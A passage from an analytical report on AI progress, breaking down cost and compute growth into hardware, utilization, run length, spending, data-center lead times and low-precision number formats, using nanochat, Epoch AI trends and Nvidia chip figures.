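| Peak FLOP per dollar | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 6.3 | 29% |
| Utilization | 11% | 50% | 4.5 | 24% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 21 | 48% |
| Cost | $43,000 | $73 | 590 | 100% |

The training compute for nanochat comes from its *Leaderboard*, which records the results of each run. The figures for GPT-2 use the chip speed and price in Gundlach (2026), *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. They also use Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 100 billion tokens, as Gundlach does.

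The hardware factor agrees with Byrnes's. Utilization contributes more than his 2.5 for optimizations, and the remaining factor of 21 is about half of the 40 he attributes to algorithms and data together. But GPT-2's training compute is very uncertain because OpenAI never reported how many times the model went through its training text. Karpathy's estimate implies about 10 passes. With 20 passes, a figure Epoch AI has used, the utilization factor falls to 2.1 and the training compute factor rises to 44, which is close to Byrnes's split.

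Gundlach thinks the true compute could reasonably be three times higher or lower than the 10-pass estimate. The utilization factor could then be from 1.5 to 14. If utilization stopped improving and everything else continued, the cost would fall by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 a year. OpenAI's training logs could narrow that range, but new experiments can't show what the company did in 2019.

The hardware factor also depends on which peak speed the analyst uses. The table uses about 990 trillion FLOP per second for an H100 with 16-bit numbers. Gundlach uses 1,979 trillion, Nvidia's 16-bit figure if the chip can skip half of the multiplications. The higher figure would double the table's hardware factor and halve nanochat's utilization, so the total would stay the same.

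The choice of peak speed matters more in Gundlach's own account, because utilization is part of the residual. That account covers an earlier replication of GPT-2, which cost Karpathy $672 in 2024. Gundlach divides the drop in cost from about $50,000 by roughly 11 for hardware and 3 for training compute, which leaves a residual of about 2.25. Using the lower peak speed would raise the residual to about 4.5. Gundlach warns that errors in the prices and the number of passes could make the true residual anything from negligible to fairly large.

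A later change to nanochat shows how easily Byrnes's second case could arise. In February 2026 Karpathy switched most of the program's calculations from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles an H100's peak speed. According to the nanochat leaderboard, training time fell only from 3.04 to 2.91 hours, a 1.04-fold gain, and each training step became slightly less effective. An analyst who multiplied the factor of 2 from the chip's specifications by the 1.04 from the leaderboard would record about twice the real gain.

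Algorithms and data are harder to separate, but researchers could measure their contributions by training old and new algorithms on old and new data, in all four combinations, on the same chips. At present the split depends partly on how analysts label each gain. Gundlach estimates that higher-quality text had the same effect as only 2 to 4 times the compute, and attributes other savings to better use of the text, such as repeating it less often. If an analyst gives data a factor of 3 and moves the rest of Byrnes's data gain to algorithms, the algorithm factor rises from 5 to 13. A forecast that assumes only hardware and algorithm gains recur then rises from 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold a year without any new evidence.

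Progress within nanochat is easier to divide because the hardware stayed the same. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that the first version, from October 2025, needed about 12 hours on eight H100s to slightly outperform GPT-2. Better software and data had therefore produced a fourfold gain by late January. The leaderboard lists the next steps individually:

| Main change | Training time before (hours) | Training time after (hours) | Factor | Log share |
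|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 3.04 | 2.91 | 1.04 | 8% |
| Larger batches of text per step | 2.91 | 2.76 | 1.05 | 10% |
| New dataset | 2.76 | 2.02 | 1.37 | 60% |
| Changes found by an automated research program | 2.02 | 1.80 | 1.12 | 22% |
| Total | 3.04 | 1.80 | 1.69 | 100% |

These factors are measurements, but they apply only to the order in which Karpathy made the changes. The dataset swap also coincided with a switch to a smaller model, so its factor may not be due to the data alone. Scores also vary randomly between runs. In Karpathy's seven runs with the new dataset, the average score beat GPT-2's, but three runs fell short.

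The total also depends heavily on the end date. At the same rental price, nanochat's cost advantage over the original GPT-2 run was about 150-fold in October 2025 and 1,000-fold in March 2026. Ending the account five months later raises the average yearly gain since 2019 from about 2.1-fold to 2.6-fold.

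## Training compute: more chips, longer runs and rising budgets

Karpathy used cheaper computation to match an old model for less money. Companies at the frontier have spent more money instead, and the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. This growth is easier to divide than software progress, because training compute is by definition the product of four quantities:

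training compute = number of chips × length of the run × peak speed per chip × utilization

### Three trends since 2018

Epoch AI estimated trends for the first three quantities. It selected models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out and fitted an exponential trend to each quantity. It then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the slopes varied.

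| Quantity | Factor per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Product of the three | 3.65 | | 100% |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17 | 3.74–4.62 | |

The product falls short of the direct estimate mainly because of missing data. For some models Epoch AI knows the number of chips but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each trend is estimated from a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27-fold a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate. Utilization may also explain some of the gap. It seems to have risen about 1.1-fold a year, which would give it a log share of 7%, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

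The split is fairly stable. Counting only the five largest models at any time raises the share due to using more chips from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold a year. The gains in speed per chip come mainly from number formats, specialised circuits and smaller transistors.

The starting year matters more for the total. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the training compute of the largest models had grown 5.3-fold a year since 2010, but only about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. One possible explanation is that early researchers used far less compute than they could have bought. They may have scaled up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better, then slowed when runs above roughly 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters. Language models followed a similar pattern. The compute of notable language models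 grew 9.5-fold a year between 2017 and 2024, but growth among the largest slowed to about fivefold a year after mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

Catching up is a one-time source of progress, so the faster rates are a poor basis for a forecast. But Epoch AI is not confident in its explanation of the 2018 slowdown, and the numbers are sensitive to outliers. Including two game-playing systems from the AlphaGo family lowers the growth rate after 2018 to 3.3-fold a year.

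### Why runs can't keep getting longer

A developer that wants a model by a certain date has to decide when to start training. Starting early allows a longer run, while waiting allows better chips for the same money and better algorithms, which are hard to bring into a run already under way. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) expresses this trade-off as a formula.

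Suppose that the FLOP a dollar buys grows exponentially at rate g, and that the developer spends a fixed budget at time S on a run that ends at time T. The total compute is then proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S). Delaying the start raises the first factor at rate g and shrinks the second at rate 1/(T − S). The developer gets the most compute when the two rates are equal, so the best length is:

T − S = 1/g

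A developer that trains for longer than this will lose to a rival that has the same budget and starts later. Faster progress in chips or algorithms makes the best run shorter, and their growth rates add. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that computation per dollar improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms threefold. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.30 and 1.10, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

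Putting other lengths into the same formula shows how much a developer loses by missing the best one:

| Length of run | Effective compute at the deadline, relative to the best length |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 16 months | 79% |
| 24 months | 46% |

A 16-month run produces a model no better than a 4-month run that ends on the same day. The benefit of longer runs also fades well before the limit. Extending a run from 4 months to 8.6 nearly doubles training compute, even with slightly older chips, but raises effective compute by only about a quarter, because the developer has to commit to its algorithms 4.6 months earlier. Measuring in FLOP therefore overstates how much the latest extensions contributed.

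Using data on 38 models, Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If the trend continues, training time will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On the central estimates, training time in December 2026 can grow by a factor of only about 1.15 before reaching the limit.

The limit on run length depends on what a developer can change during a run. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.6 years when only hardware improved, and 6.5 months when algorithms and budgets improved too. If the developer can add newly bought chips to a run but has to keep the original algorithms, the limit is 10.2 months. The formula doesn't fit a developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's chips, because that developer does better to wait and rent far more chips for a short run just before the deadline.

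The limit also falls when algorithms improve faster. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 4.5-fold a year, which would shorten the best run length to 6.7 months. It predicted that runs would stop getting longer and might even get shorter. If runs did get shorter, training compute would grow more slowly for a while, even as effective compute grew faster.

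If training runs stop getting longer, more and faster chips would raise training compute by 1.69 × 1.41, or about 2.4-fold a year, down from 4.2-fold. Part of that drop is an artefact, because the three growth factors multiply to less than the measured total. Dividing the measured 4.17 by 1.53, the annual growth in run length, gives 2.7-fold instead. Over four years, compute would then grow between 32-fold and 55-fold, compared with about 300-fold on the old trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports the lower rate, reporting that the performance of the leading clusters has doubled every nine months, or grown 2.5-fold a year, through more and better chips.

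Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster. The number of chips in the largest runs would have to grow 2.6-fold a year (1.69 × 1.53), and the additional chips would need funding.

### Growth in dollars and growth in compute per dollar

Training compute also equals dollars spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, so its growth can be split between the two. Redwood Research multiplies 2.6-fold yearly growth in spending by 1.35-fold growth in FLOP per dollar to get about 3.5-fold growth in compute. On a log scale, spending accounts for 76% of that growth.

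Larger budgets pay for both more chips and longer runs, so they are not a separate source of progress. For the largest runs, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run grew 2.6-fold a year, the same as Redwood Research's figure for spending. A forecast of 3.5-fold growth without longer runs therefore assumes that the money that used to extend runs will buy more chips instead.

Spending is an input-dependent source of progress, and so far it has grown very fast. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending grew about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was $17.0 billion, so this spending equaled nearly 60% of revenue. Even if the company spent all its revenue on compute, spending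 would rise only 1.7-fold. Growth beyond that has to come from higher revenue or outside investors.

Revenue has kept up so far. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's revenue rose 47% that quarter, after rising 144% the quarter before. At the slower rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

Spending can grow faster than compute when prices rise. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter compute bill, on short-term rentals, which cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% during the year. A developer that spends four times as much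 but pays 30% more per unit gets only about 3.1 times as much compute.

The cloud companies that build most of the data centers are spending heavily too:

- Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made over $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates.
- Nine of the largest cloud companies will spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, a 60% increase, in a forecast by the market analysts TrendForce that appears in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.
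- US investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data center buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter, against an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, includes equipment that has nothing to do with AI, so the increase is more informative than the level.

Epoch AI estimates that capital expenditure on AI worldwide is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of gross world product. At TrendForce's growth rate of 60% a year, it would increase tenfold in just under five years and reach nearly a tenth of today's world product. The size of the world economy also limits revenue growth. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at a yearly rate of $105 billion in August. They calculate that tripling every year would bring it to the size of the world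 economy in about six years, though they don't consider this a reasonable forecast. Either growth will slow within that time, or AI will have transformed the economy. Redwood Research expected a slowdown by around 2029 because of limits on investment or chip factory capacity.

Part of the leading developers' growth in computing power comes from taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, a one-time source because that share cannot exceed 100%. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world total at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Once their share stops rising, the two companies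 can grow only as fast as the total supply. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

If spending levelled off, compute would keep growing for a while, because each year's purchases add to a stock of chips that still work. When purchases have grown 2.5-fold each year for a long time, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of the stock. If purchases then stayed flat and no chips wore out, the stock would grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third. Better chips would raise these growth rates for compute, and retiring old ones would lower them.

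### Do lead times slow the growth of spending?

Money may also take longer to turn into compute as the sums get larger. Epoch AI made this argument in an essay based on figures from mid-2025. No investor will pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because nobody knows whether it will pay off. Investors will instead fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait until the developer has built it, trained a model and sold access to it, and then decide about the next one. Each expansion runs into slower kinds of construction than the last:

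| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

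Lead time rises by four to five years over the four tenfold increases from $30 million to $300 billion, hence Epoch AI's rule that each tenfold increase adds about a year. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, it would get there around 2035, growing about 1.5-fold a year on average.

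The essay acknowledges several weaknesses. Investors may not have to wait for sales if benchmarks become good enough at predicting economic value. Developers can also build data centers faster than the typical one to two years. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. There is little evidence on how much time extra money can save, and Epoch AI allows that a tenfold increase might add only four months.

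Events in 2026 suggest that investors don't wait for returns. Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in US infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the project, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. Lenders agreed partly because Broadcom and Google, which profit from the project, promised to cover some of the losses if payments stop. Spending also sped up. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, whereas the lead-time argument started from 2.2-fold growth and predicted a slowdown.

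Construction also kept pace. The computing power of the largest data center grew from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The record doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs follow the largest sites, this growth would offset much of the loss from run lengths. Better chips account for some of it, since the record for electrical power at one site has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI (2025) also found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less.

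There are still some signs of the predicted delays. In the schedule Epoch AI compiled in June 2026, the largest site grows from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or 2.2-fold a year, and no site sets a new record in the first 15 months. Companies may have unannounced plans, so the true pace could be faster. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies delivered capacity late. Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals also suggest that cheaper long-term capacity was not available soon enough.

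So lead times had not slowed the growth of spending by late 2026, but developers had not yet reached the last row of the table. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Orders on that scale would be a harder test of the argument if they required new chip factories.

### Giving one run a larger share of the chips

A developer divides its compute stock, meaning all the chips it owns or rents, among serving customers, running research experiments and training its next large model. It can enlarge its largest training run without adding chips by moving some from other uses, but only until it has no more to move.

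Suppose a developer's stock of chips triples each year, and over two years the developer raises the share used in its largest run from 10% to 50%. That share grows 2.2-fold a year, so the run's compute grows 6.7-fold a year. In the third year the share stays at 50%, so compute growth falls back to threefold. An analyst who fitted a trend to the first two years would forecast more than twice that growth. Epoch AI expects an effect of this kind, and estimated that developers could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after investment slowed.

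Epoch AI's decomposition already includes the gain from using a larger share of a developer's chips for its largest run. That gain is part of the 1.69-fold growth in chip numbers, which is the growth of developers' stocks multiplied by any change in that share. Adding it as a fourth source would count it twice. To forecast chip numbers, however, an analyst needs to know how much of their growth came from the changing share, and developers rarely publish that.

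Developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, which limits the share they can give to a single training run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI newsletter, discusses a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that such a run would have needed at least 200,000. It would probably have occupied about half of the company's chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, OpenAI used 44% of its compute to serve customers. A developer that did the same could give a single run at most 56% of its chips, and only by stopping every experiment. If its runs had previously used 10% of its chips, that share could grow by at most a factor of 5.6.

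Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, so stopping those experiments to free compute for a larger final run can slow later software progress.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in 2025. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, the company's previous large model, because reinforcement learning offered similar gains for far less compute. You's forecast put a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP no earlier than 2027. By then, such a run will take a much smaller share of a leading developer's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, so a run that needs 250,000 H100s for three months would use about 15% of those chips instead of half.

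## Chips: number formats, specialised circuits and smaller transistors

Faster chips account for about a quarter of the growth in training compute since 2018. Some of the improvements that made them faster can continue for years, while others are close to a limit.

### Why narrower numbers and matrix circuits are faster

A decade ago most neural networks used 32 bits for each number. Developers have since moved to 16, 8 and sometimes 4. Halving the bits lets the same wires and memory carry twice as many numbers. It also shrinks the arithmetic circuits by more than half, because the work of multiplying two numbers digit by digit grows with the square of their length. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally, lists the chip area of a multiplier as 7,700 square microns for 32-bit numbers, 1,640 for 16-bit numbers and 282 for 8-bit integers.

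Matrix instructions reduce the energy a chip uses on overhead. Before doing any arithmetic, a chip has to fetch an instruction and the numbers to work on. In Dally's figures, this takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for one 16-bit multiplication and addition. A matrix instruction makes the chip multiply two small blocks of numbers at once, which spreads the 30 picojoules over far more arithmetic. The overhead falls to 22% of the arithmetic's energy with 16-bit numbers and 16% with 8-bit integers. That leaves little headroom, since removing the last 16% would make the chip at most 1.16 times as efficient.

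Structured sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications. Developers set two of every four neighbouring parameters to zero, and the chip multiplies only the other two. This doubles the chip's peak speed, but only for models pruned this way.

### Dally's account of a 5,000-fold gain

Nvidia's K20X chip, from 2012, had a peak speed of 3.94 trillion operations per second. The B200, from 2024, reaches 20,000 trillion when it runs a finished model. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, divides this gain of roughly 5,000-fold among five sources:

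| Source | Factor over 12 years | Log share | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats (32 bits to 4) | 32 | 41% | 1.33 |
| Complex instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5 | 30% | 1.23 |
| Manufacturing process | 3 | 13% | 1.10 |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 8% | 1.06 |
| Die size (area of silicon) | 2 | 8% | 1.06 |
| Total | 4,800 | 100% | 2.03 |

If all five sources repeat, speed per chip will grow 17-fold in four years. If only the manufacturing process and die size repeat, it will grow 1.16-fold a year, or 1.8-fold in four years.

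Dally's 2023 version of the same account stopped at the previous chip, the H100, with a total gain of 1,000 times. Comparing the two versions shows that, in the latest step, number formats contributed a factor of 2, die size another 2 and the manufacturing process only 1.2. Complex instructions and sparsity, which account for 38% of the 12-year gain, contributed nothing in this step.

Die size is also an unusual source of progress. The B200 joins two dies, each about as large as chipmaking machines can print in one exposure. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) puts that limit at 858 square millimetres. Nvidia could join more dies, but each would add to the silicon and power needed. Dally reports that energy efficiency improved 1,250-fold, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that the newer chip draws about four times as much power.

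### Testing the account

The slides give the factors as round numbers and don't derive them. The total also compares 32-bit speed in 2012 with 4-bit speed in 2024, and assumes that every model uses structured sparsity.

Training has gained much less. According to Epoch AI, the Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system, a version of the B200, performs 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity. That is about 630 times the K20X's 32-bit speed. Using 8-bit numbers raises the gain to about 1,270 times.

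Peak speed can also overstate how much faster models run, because a chip often waits for data. Epoch AI found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its main memory, doubled only about every four years, which makes an eightfold gain in 12 years. Replacing 32-bit numbers with 4-bit ones lets the same bandwidth carry eight times as many, so the two gains together would have sped up a task limited by bandwidth about 64-fold.

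Epoch AI's list of chip speeds allows a second split of Dally's total, based on speeds that Nvidia publishes:

| Step | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit speed, from the K20X to the GB200's chip | 23 | 37% |
| From ordinary 32-bit circuits to 16-bit matrix circuits | 28 | 39% |
| From 16 bits to 8 | 2 | 8% |
| From 8 bits to 4 | 2 | 8% |
| Structured sparsity | 2 | 8% |
| Total | 5,100 | 100% |

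Even with the old format and no matrix instructions, speed per chip rose 23-fold, or about 1.3x a year. Dally's factors for process and die size multiply to only 6, or 1.16x a year. Epoch AI found that the number of transistors on machine learning chips doubled every 2.9 years, which would be an 18-fold increase over 12 years. Designers used many of the extra transistors for matrix circuits, and Dally seems to credit the resulting speed to the matrix instructions, which probably explains why his factors are lower. So 1.16x a year is too low a forecast of the gains from smaller transistors and larger dies.

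Across many chips, Epoch AI finds that speed in 16-bit operations has grown 36% a year. This measure is imperfect because the underlying list gives the speed of ordinary circuits for the H100 but of matrix circuits for the B200, which makes the 16-bit figure jump 17-fold in one generation. The 32-bit series has no such jump and shows a similar trend, so 1.3x to 1.36x a year is a reasonable estimate of growth within a fixed format.

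Such comparisons can inadvertently include speedups from sparsity. One Epoch AI page describes the H100 as 59 times faster with 8-bit integers than with 32-bit numbers, but the speeds in its own table give a ratio of about 30. The higher figure matches the ratio calculated from Nvidia's 8-bit speed with structured sparsity.

### Speed per chip and speed per dollar

A developer with a fixed budget cares about speed per dollar, which has grown more slowly than speed per chip because chips have become more expensive. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, according to Epoch AI, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. Over the nine years between them, speed per chip grew about 1.8x a year and speed per dollar about 1.5x. Larger dies raise speed per dollar much less than speed per chip, since two dies cost more to make than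 one.

Epoch AI also estimated the performance per dollar of all the AI chips sold in each quarter. It measured performance as each chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations with half the bits gets the same score. This removes most of the gain from narrower formats. By this measure, performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

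That record is too short to extrapolate with much confidence. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. The three years of data contain only one full change of chip generation, so the fitted rate depends heavily on when that change happened. In the longer record in *Trends in machine learning hardware*, 32-bit operations per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, or grew 39% a year.

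Prices can also change without better technology. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This is partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin. If developers moved most of their spending to chips with lower margins, they would get a one-time increase in performance per dollar.

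### How much precision is left to give up?

Developers take years to adopt a new number format after chips support it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) identified the training format of 272 notable models. Both common 16-bit formats were used in half of new models by about the third year and became the default within five. If that pattern holds, 8-bit training will become standard around 2028, and 4-bit training may follow later. Leading developers are probably ahead of this schedule, because early adopters tend to train the largest models and disclose the least. If each switch doubles peak speed and takes four years, new formats raise peak speed by a factor of 1.19 a year.

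Peak speed overstates what a developer gains, because coarser numbers make a model worse. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at different precisions. They found that using fewer bits has the same effect on the loss as removing parameters. A model with N parameters trained in P-bit numbers performs like one with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

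parameters. The constant γ measures sensitivity to rounding. The cube appears because developers round three parts of the calculation: the parameters, the intermediate results and the attention computation.

Suppose that training cost is proportional to the number of bits. A value of 4 for γ then gives the lowest cost at 7.6 bits, which agrees with the paper's estimate of 7 to 8. The same value gives the following trade-off:

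| Bits | Effective parameters, as a share of actual parameters | Speed relative to 16 bits | Compute-equivalent gain over 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 2 | 1.37 |
| 4 | 25% | 4 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 6% | 8 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1% | 16 | 0.18 |

Under this law, moving from 16 bits to 8 gives a 1.37-fold gain rather than a twofold one, and going on to 4 bits loses most of that gain. The optimal number of bits doesn't depend on the compute budget unless the developer fixes the model's size in advance, in which case it rises with the amount of training data.

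Kumar and colleagues fitted the law to integer formats and a fixed architecture, and tested it only on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. Later methods have moved the optimum. *QuEST* (2025) reports stable training with 1-bit parameters and intermediate results, and finds the best trade-off at about 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), which rounds only the parameters, still assumes that effective size levels off as bits increase. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) finds that the earlier law fits poorly at low precision in floating-point formats, the kind developers mostly use for training. It also finds that, at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse, which could become a serious limit as training runs grow.

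### Evidence from training at 4 bits

A 4-bit floating-point number can take only 15 values, from −6 to 6. Nvidia's NVFP4 format makes up for this by giving each block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so it uses about 4.5 bits per number. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens this way and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end.

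Using the scaling law for loss, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a 1.5% gap is equivalent to training with about 2.3 times less compute. Nvidia's chips do 4-bit arithmetic two to three times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic. Measured by loss, the effect of switching to 4-bit would then be somewhere between a slight setback and a 1.3-fold gain in effective compute. This is only a rough estimate because the constants come from a different dataset.

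The 4-bit model compares much more favorably on benchmarks. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It was slightly better at mathematics and about three points worse at coding. Judged by most of these tests, the developer would keep nearly the full speed-up. Nvidia also found that switching to 16-bit numbers near the end of training narrows the gap in loss.

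Neither version of the calculation allows for the layers that have to stay at higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when every layer used 4-bit numbers. They had to keep the last 15% of the network in 16-bit numbers. If those layers account for 15% of the arithmetic, and a chip is four times as fast at 4 bits as it is at 16 bits, the arithmetic as a whole runs only 2.8 times as fast.

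Their best recipe cut the loss gap with 16-bit training to less than 1.2% for that model and 0.81% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, so short experiments are a poor guide. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) still reports a gap of 1.39% for a 124-billion-parameter model, down from 1.73% with an older method. In its experiments with much smaller models, the gap shrank as training compute grew.

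Average loss may also understate the damage. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on invented biographies and controlled how often each fact appeared. With 4-bit arithmetic, the models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to learn a fact, although the loss was only 0.5% higher. When the researchers mixed the biographies into ordinary web text, the models needed 1.52 times as many. A twofold speed-up from 4-bit arithmetic would therefore make models learn rare facts only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. The main experiments used models with about 40 million parameters or fewer, and the effect at larger scales is unknown.

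A developer still training in 16 bits could raise peak speed four- to sixfold by moving to 4 bits. The useful gain is smaller, perhaps 1.4-fold to threefold, because quality falls and some layers stay at 16 bits. A developer already training in 8 bits has less to gain, probably between nothing and twofold.

Only two halvings remain between 4 bits and the minimum of one bit. If each doubled peak speed, number formats could deliver another fourfold gain, which would last less than five years at the pace in Dally's account. Past halvings sometimes more than doubled speed. In Dally's figures, the two halvings from 32 bits to 8 gave a 16-fold gain, but going from 8 to 4 gave a twofold one. The GB300 gets a threefold gain from going from 8 bits to 4, partly by giving up speed elsewhere. According to Epoch AI, its 8-bit integer speed is about one-thirtieth of the GB200's.

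Dally is more optimistic. In the 2024 slides, he expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make chips another ten times as energy-efficient, not counting gains from more efficient models. A small Nvidia test chip offers some support, because it does 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, about ten times as many as the H100. However, it reached that figure with 4-bit numbers, half of its inputs set to zero and a very low voltage, which slows a chip down. Blackwell chips have since adopted 4-bit numbers with shared scale factors, so Nvidia has already made some of these gains.

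Reducing data movement may offer the largest remaining savings. Reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, more than 170 times as much energy as multiplying it. Dally also suggests storing numbers as logarithms, which would cut the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number from 33% with integers to 9%. He gives no date for the tenfold gain. Energy efficiency improved about 1.8x a year between 2012 and 2024, and a tenfold gain would sustain that pace for about four years.

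### Does growth in speed per chip already include format changes?

The figure of 1.41x a year for speed per chip, used earlier to divide the growth in training compute, includes format changes. For each model, Epoch AI takes the chip's peak speed in the format the developer used for training. When the developer didn't disclose the format, Epoch AI assumes 16-bit numbers on matrix circuits if the chip has them. For ImageGPT, a 2020 image model trained on V100 chips, this assumption gives a speed of 125 trillion operations per second per chip. A V100 does only about 16 trillion with ordinary 32-bit circuits, so the choice of format changes the compute estimate eightfold.

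An analyst who multiplies 1.41 by a separate factor for number formats will therefore count the same gain twice. Formats seem to have contributed little to the 1.41x. Growth within a fixed format was 1.36x a year, which is about 90% of the total on a log scale. The remaining 1.04x a year could easily be noise, since the estimate of 1.41 has a range of 1.36 to 1.48. Leading developers probably made most of their move to 16-bit matrix circuits at the very start of the period. That would explain why the trend rises to 1.6x a year if it starts in 2017, when Nvidia released the V100.

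If number formats stopped contributing, training compute would still grow about 4.0x a year, down from 4.17x. A forecast based only on Dally's factors for process and die size would be 3.4x, which is probably too pessimistic.

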